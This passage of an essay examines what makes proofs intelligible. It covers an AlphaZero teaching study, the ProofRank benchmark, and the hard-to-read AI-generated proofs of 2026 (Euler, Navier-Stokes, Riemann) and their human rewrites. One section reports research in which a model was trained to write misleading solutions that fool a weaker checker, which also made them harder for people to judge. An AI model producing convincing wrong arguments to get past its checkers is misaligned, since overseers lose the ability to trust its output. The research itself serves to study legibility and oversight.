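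Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts. They chose moves in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and were then tested on new positions. These are the percentages of positions in which they found AlphaZero's move, according to the preprint:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
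| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

In one example, most players would use a rook to continue their attack on a weakened king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues found it hard to put such concepts into words without oversimplifying them, so the grandmasters learned from examples. Their comments suggested they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans.

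All four grandmasters improved, but the percentages suggest that each test had only 12 or 16 positions. If so, the fourth found just one more move than before. No comparison group practised on other positions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style or to the test.

It is also unclear how much the teachability test contributed, because the researchers did not teach the grandmasters any of the concepts it rejected. If the grandmasters had learned those equally well, the machine's progress would have been no guide to what people can learn. Schut and colleagues caution that teaching a machine may differ from teaching people.

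Still, this stand-in had not learned from human games, so the teachability test didn't rely on a human model. The novelty test did use human games, but someone who only wanted intelligible concepts could leave it out. The choice of human readers mattered more, because a club player might have learned nothing from the same positions. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters partly because the new concepts might be just within their reach, and relied on their ability to recognize a pattern from examples. "Another machine can learn it" is a definition that doesn't specify an audience, but the experiment is evidence of its usefulness only for some of the best chess players in the world.

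### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used a weaker language model as the stand-in for human readers. Using school mathematics problems, they found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder for people to check. People working under a time limit made nearly twice as many errors when judging the more heavily optimized solutions.

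Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model to write correct solutions that a much smaller model would accept, and incorrect solutions that would fool it. They trained the smaller model to tell the difference, and over repeated rounds it became harder to fool. People working under a time limit also became better at judging the solutions that were meant to be helpful, even though the training hadn't used their judgements. This is the most direct evidence that writing for a machine can help human readers.

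But people became worse at judging the solutions meant to mislead. The training had taught the large model to make both good and bad arguments convincing. This is close to Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about systems that have information about their judges. The smaller model was a human model in this sense, because it had learned from human text and the arguments it accepted also tended to convince people.

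The experiment measured whether people could tell correct from incorrect solutions, not whether they understood them. The problems also required only concepts that most adults know. A small model might be a poor guide to whether a mathematician could follow a proof in an unfamiliar field, because the difficulty there may come from missing knowledge.

### Scoring proofs with a language model

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge which proofs are easier to follow. Its benchmark, ProofRank, contains 382 problems from high-school competitions and compares two models only on problems that both solved correctly and completely.

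| Measure | How ProofRank scores it |
|---|---|
| Conciseness | A model shortens the proof as much as possible without changing the argument, and the score depends on how much it could remove |
| Computational ease | A model judges which of two proofs relies less on tedious calculation |
| Cognitive simplicity | A model judges which of two proofs is easier to follow |
| Diversity | A model groups several solutions to the same problem by technique, and more varied solutions score higher |
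| Adaptivity | A model checks whether a correct solution uses the technique requested |

Petrov and colleagues call these measures proxies because they don't think any objective notion of proof quality is easy to quantify. Mathematicians have different tastes and backgrounds, and asking them is expensive and may give inconsistent results. A proxy measures something more definite and lets users decide how much of it they want. For example, one model wrote solutions that were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary. This would annoy an expert, but a beginner might need some of the extra detail.

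Petrov and colleagues say that neither end of the scale is better for everyone on four of the five measures. On the fifth, adaptivity, a higher score is always better. Adaptivity is also the only measure that starts from a request. Once a student has asked for a proof that uses a particular technique, there is no need to guess which technique would suit them.

Petrov and colleagues call the measures "deliberately reader-independent", but add that what counts as cognitively simple depends on who is reading. The judge is a language model, so it can draw on everything in its training text about what people find difficult. It agreed with human judgements of cognitive simplicity 85.3% of the time and of computational ease 82.1% of the time, about as often as the human judges agreed with one another.

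These human judges were three of the researchers. An outside judge with International Mathematical Olympiad-level experience agreed with them to a similar extent, but compared only 22 pairs of proofs on each measure. The language model may therefore be a good stand-in for people who are skilled at competition mathematics. The comparisons don't show whether its preferred proofs would be easier for a typical student, or whether anyone would understand them better.

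The results for conciseness suggest how much a stand-in's knowledge can matter. Choosing the proof with fewer words agreed with the human judges only 42.3% of the time, while the measure based on shortening agreed with them 59.9% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with one another. Deciding which words a proof can do without, unlike counting them, requires some idea of what a reader can fill in, and the model that did the shortening had learned from human text.

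Petrov and colleagues also asked the models to write proofs that were easier to follow. This typically raised their ratings for cognitive simplicity by 66 points, so the judge would pick the new proofs over the old ones only about 54% of the time. Asking for harder proofs had a much larger effect, lowering the ratings by 262 points. The models may already have been writing proofs that were about as simple as they could make them. But they may also be unable to identify what would make a proof easier, or the judge may be unable to recognize it.

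When Petrov and colleagues included incorrect solutions, the rankings changed substantially. The five most accurate models lost points in 18 out of 20 cases, mostly because weaker models' wrong solutions were often simple. An argument is easier to follow if it leaves out the difficult part. Any measure of how easy a proof seems therefore needs a separate check that the proof is correct.

### A cleaner test for mathematics

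Language models are useful stand-ins for human readers when the goal is only to produce readable proofs, and their knowledge of people is probably an advantage. But they can't show that intelligibility is independent of people, because their agreement with people may come from training on human writing. AlphaZero's student avoids this problem, but chess positions are very different from proofs.

A similar experiment in mathematics could use a program that had learned to prove theorems by trial and error, without seeing any human proofs. Researchers would give it a collection of correct proofs and record which ones helped it prove new theorems. They would then test how much people learned from each proof in the collection. If people also learned more from the proofs that had helped the program, a machine without a model of people would have predicted what people find intelligible. People would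 still have chosen the axioms and theorems, but they would not have directly influenced how the program learned to reason.

The result might also depend on the program's memory. A program that could keep track of thousands of unrelated facts might learn a great deal from proofs that no person could follow. Researchers could limit it to about four items at a time, like human working memory, but they would then be using a simple model of a human reader.

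## Machine-made proofs of 2026 that were correct and hard to read

In 2026, AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems with proofs that hardly anyone could read, and people began to rewrite them. These rewrites may be larger examples of what Morris did when she added explanatory sentences to a proof without changing its logical content. If so, they are evidence against definitions of intelligibility based only on the formal proof. But it is hard to tell whether the rewrites kept the same logical steps.

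### The most horrendous proof

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, spent about a year using language models to study fluid equations. The Euler equations describe a fluid that flows without friction. The two wanted to know whether a smooth outside force could make such a fluid "blow up", meaning reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, they had a proof on August 15 that it could. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Lean had verified it by August 22. Buckmaster called the first machine-written version that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read".

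The two then went through the proof step by step, trying to understand it and rewrite it so that other researchers could follow it, but they didn't finish. Word of their progress reached OpenAI, in circumstances that the two sides dispute, and the pair released three papers on September 7, earlier than planned. Buckmaster apologized for one of the papers, which he described as "AI slop".

The reports show how Buckmaster explained the proof to another expert, but they don't list what the rewriting changed. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) learned some of the key ideas from him by phone and summarized the strategy, which comes from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The strategy is to start with one flow and repeatedly add small, rapidly oscillating corrections. The slower parts of the flow amplify each correction exponentially until it becomes dominant, just in time for the next one.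 Tao compared this to convex integration, another technique for building solutions out of finer and finer oscillations, except that here the fast waves have hardly any effect on the slow ones.

The comparison is brief and informative for specialists but means nothing to other readers. Quanta described the same strategy to its general readers as an infinite sequence of layers that combine in an "infinite cascade", and didn't mention convex integration. Neither description adds a step to the proof, and each depends on a judgement about what its readers already know.

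Buckmaster probably didn't need a theory of readers to rewrite the proof. He had to understand it himself, and other specialists were likely to get stuck where he did.

The language models already had implicit information about readers, yet the first version of their proof was very hard to read. One possible reason is that training a model only to get the right answer can make its solutions harder to follow, as Kirchner and colleagues found. A system can have a model of human readers and still write badly if its task doesn't require using that model.

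### A complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere

On August 23, Alpöge announced that he had also found a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere. This settled a question in geometry that Heinz Hopf raised in 1947 and that nLab's *6-sphere* calls the Hopf problem.

A complex structure covers a sphere with overlapping pieces and labels the points in each piece with complex numbers, so that the labels fit together in a well-behaved way where the pieces overlap. An ordinary sphere needs only two pieces, one covering everything except the north pole and the other covering everything except the south pole. Where they overlap, a point labeled z in the first piece is labeled 1/z in the second. On the six-dimensional sphere, each point needs three complex numbers, and nobody knew whether the labels could be made to fit.

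Alpöge's paper, written with Anthropic's model Claude, was nearly 100 pages long. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid described it as "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Alpöge agreed, and said he had been too excited to take the time to explain the result clearly. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago then wrote an expository note that streamlined and clarified the arguments. Separately, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI formally proved a version of the statement.

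It isn't clear that the three texts about the theorem contain the same proof. Abouzaid said that mathematicians had only just begun to work out how Alpöge's argument was connected to the formal one. Streamlining an argument can mean replacing some of its steps, so Engel may have changed the logic as well as the presentation.

### A paper and a formal proof released together

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, looks like a better test. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says AI agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and translating it into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours. On September 8, the company released a paper for people and a Lean version for computers.

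OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is well over 100 pages long. It gives a physical description of the flow and an outline of the proof before beginning the technical construction on page 24. The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti, speeding up as it shrinks while its energy stays finite. Lean can check a proof without a physical description, so this one is there for human readers.

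Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that the Lean proof doesn't match the proof in the paper. Ordinary mathematical prose is ambiguous, and a translator has to decide what it means. For example, "every function in the family is bounded by a constant" could mean that one constant works for all the functions or that each function has its own. If the functions are the constants 1, 2, 3 and so on, the second reading is true and the first is false.

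Hansen also argues that resolving such ambiguities is, in general, harder than any computational problem, even the halting problem. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop, and no program can solve it in every case.

The Lean proof is still a proof of the theorem it states. But if Hansen is right, we can't assume that a paper and its formal version have the same logical content, even when their authors publish them as a pair. This is also a problem for audience-free definitions that measure the formal proof. To apply such a definition to a paper, a reader first has to use background knowledge to decide what the paper means.

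### Three proofs in order of digestion

On November 20, Alpöge and his collaborators released three more results, all with Lean proofs. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed them in order of how "digested" they were:

| Result | What people could read |
|---|---|
| Euler equations blow up without an outside force | A human-readable proof |
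| Navier–Stokes equations blow up without an outside force | A "technically human-readable" paper that needed more work |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | Only Lean code |

Tao could follow the general strategy of the Navier–Stokes proof. The proof uses a computer to construct an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution exists nearby. He noted that this was one of the routes experts had expected, which probably made the strategy easier for them to recognize in a rough draft.

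Since the three theorems are different, the list shows only that correct proofs can vary greatly in how intelligible they are. The later history of the Riemann proof is more useful, because people soon produced other versions of it.

### Seventeen million lines, and then 76,000

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The generalized Riemann hypothesis extends the conjecture to a family of related functions.

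Alpöge and Claude's Lean proof had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Only one of the files contained comments, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026). Alpöge also had versions in ordinary language, but they ran to more than 250,000 pages and he didn't release them, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Reading them at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years. In one version, the proof of the first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½.

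Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released two much shorter Lean versions. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) confirms that both versions state exactly the same five theorems as the original.

| Version | Lines of code (approximate) | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 175,187 |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 801 |
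| Compact edition | 76,000 | 792 |

The compact edition is meant to have as few lines as possible. The readable edition has a clearer structure, extensive documentation and a navigation guide. Even without the documentation, it contains about four times as much code. Its makers evidently didn't expect the shortest version to be the easiest for people to read. If they were right, ranking proofs by brevity alone would put the two editions in the wrong order. Line count is a crude measure of length, though, because a programmer can put more on each line.

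Other mathematicians wrote guides to the proof. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft with the help of several language models. It covers only the Riemann zeta function, in the style of classical analytic number theory, and works through the simplest case in full. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements without proving any of them outright.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) summarizes the proof in three steps and includes a map of its fourteen components and a glossary. The first step, which contains nearly all the difficulty, shows that a weighted sum over prime numbers stays below a limit throughout some very long ranges. The second step rules out zeros of the zeta function to the right of the critical line, because such a zero would push the sum above that limit. The third uses a symmetry of the function to rule out zeros to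 the left.

A number theorist would almost certainly learn more in an afternoon from either guide than from the Lean code, even though both guides contain far less of the proof. A reader trained in classical methods might prefer Rubinstein's guide, while one who wants to know which part of the code to study might prefer the map.

### Better arguments or better explanations

Perhaps these proofs became easier to read because people found better arguments. The Riemann proof is some evidence for this. Jay reports that volunteers who tried to shorten the original by deleting unused code could remove only about 8%, and never got the result to compile. Sernau's team removed more than 99% by rewriting it, so they must have found more economical ways to derive many of the results. The new versions might therefore do better on audience-free accounts such as Wilhelm's, and on measures like those in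 the Mathlib compression study. The same could be true of Engel's note.

This is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for the documentation in the readable edition. The edition's comments, like the sentences Morris added, aren't part of the formal proof. Researchers could give some number theorists the edition with its comments and others the same code without them, then test what each group understood. Any difference would have to come from the comments. The mathematicians who compared two layouts of the same algebraic argument provide weaker evidence of this kind, since they only reported preferring one.

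Applying an audience-free definition of good documentation can still require judgments about readers. A defender of such definitions could point to properties of the text, such as a summary at the start of every section. But a summary helps only if readers know the words in it, so whoever writes it has to decide which words they know.

The 2026 cases can't settle the question by themselves. There are only a few of them, and most of the judgements come from leading experts who had seen the proofs for a few days at most. The authors were also in a hurry, which may be the only reason some of the texts were bad. None of these reports includes a test of whether anyone understood the rewritten version better.

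López-Corona's "understanding audit", proposed in *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics* (2026), suggests what such a test might include. At least one person responsible for a machine-made result should be able to reconstruct the decisive reasoning. The people in charge should also be able to diagnose a serious error and apply the argument to a nearby case. López-Corona proposes the audit for governing such projects and says that it isn't a validated measure.

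### Whether an unreadable proof is worth having

In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable to mathematicians. They call a proof correct if someone could translate it into a formal system. In a 2024 draft, they say that a valuable proof must help mathematicians understand the structures they study. A proof that no human mathematician can understand doesn't do this, even if it settles an important question.

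Their main example of work that was intelligible but full of errors is Henri Poincaré's 1895 paper *Analysis Situs*, which launched algebraic topology. One of his false claims led him to formulate the Poincaré conjecture, and work on that conjecture later contributed to several Fields Medals. Poincaré's readers could evidently reason with his ideas before anyone had repaired the proofs.

Weatherall and Wolfson also mention the philosopher Fenner Tanswell's argument that an informal proof can generally be formalized in many ways. If so, an informal proof may have no single logical content for a rewrite to preserve. That would make it harder to show that a rewrite changed a proof's intelligibility but not its content, but it would also make it harder to define a paper's intelligibility by measuring "its" formal proof. Weatherall and Wolfson don't define intelligibility themselves, and they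 assume that the relevant readers are working mathematicians.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, an essay written months before the Riemann proof, former research mathematician David Bessis argues that unintelligible proofs, even correct ones, add nothing to the body of mathematics that people can build on. He calls such proofs literally meaningless, because the human brain is so far the only hardware that can make sense of mathematics.

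One of his examples, unlike the others, starts with a proof that people understood and ends with one they found hard to use. Maryna Viazovska had won a Fields Medal for showing how to pack spheres as densely as possible in 8 and 24 dimensions. In early 2026 the company Math Inc used AI to translate this work into about 200,000 lines of Lean. The mathematicians who maintain formal libraries objected that the code had no intelligible interface, so nobody could easily use its parts in other proofs. To add it to a library, someone would have to find general definitions and make them fit with everything else there. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls this process "canonization" and says that it often changes the definitions and sometimes even the theorem. The result would therefore differ from the original code in content as well as clarity.

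Bessis also quotes Daniel Litt's comparison of human and AI solutions to the same research problems. Litt found that readers could usually identify the main ideas in the human solutions, while in the AI solutions they were often "completely unclear". The humans also tended to invent useful terms and objects. Since the solutions could use different arguments, Litt's observation is compatible with the view that the human solutions were simply better mathematics.

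Bessis ties meaning to the human brain, but he expects machines to eventually become capable of canonization too. He says that even superhuman mathematics would require it, because there are limits on what any system can compute. If he is right, some of the work of organizing a proof would help any reader, human or not. He doesn't say how to separate that work from the part that depends on human brains.
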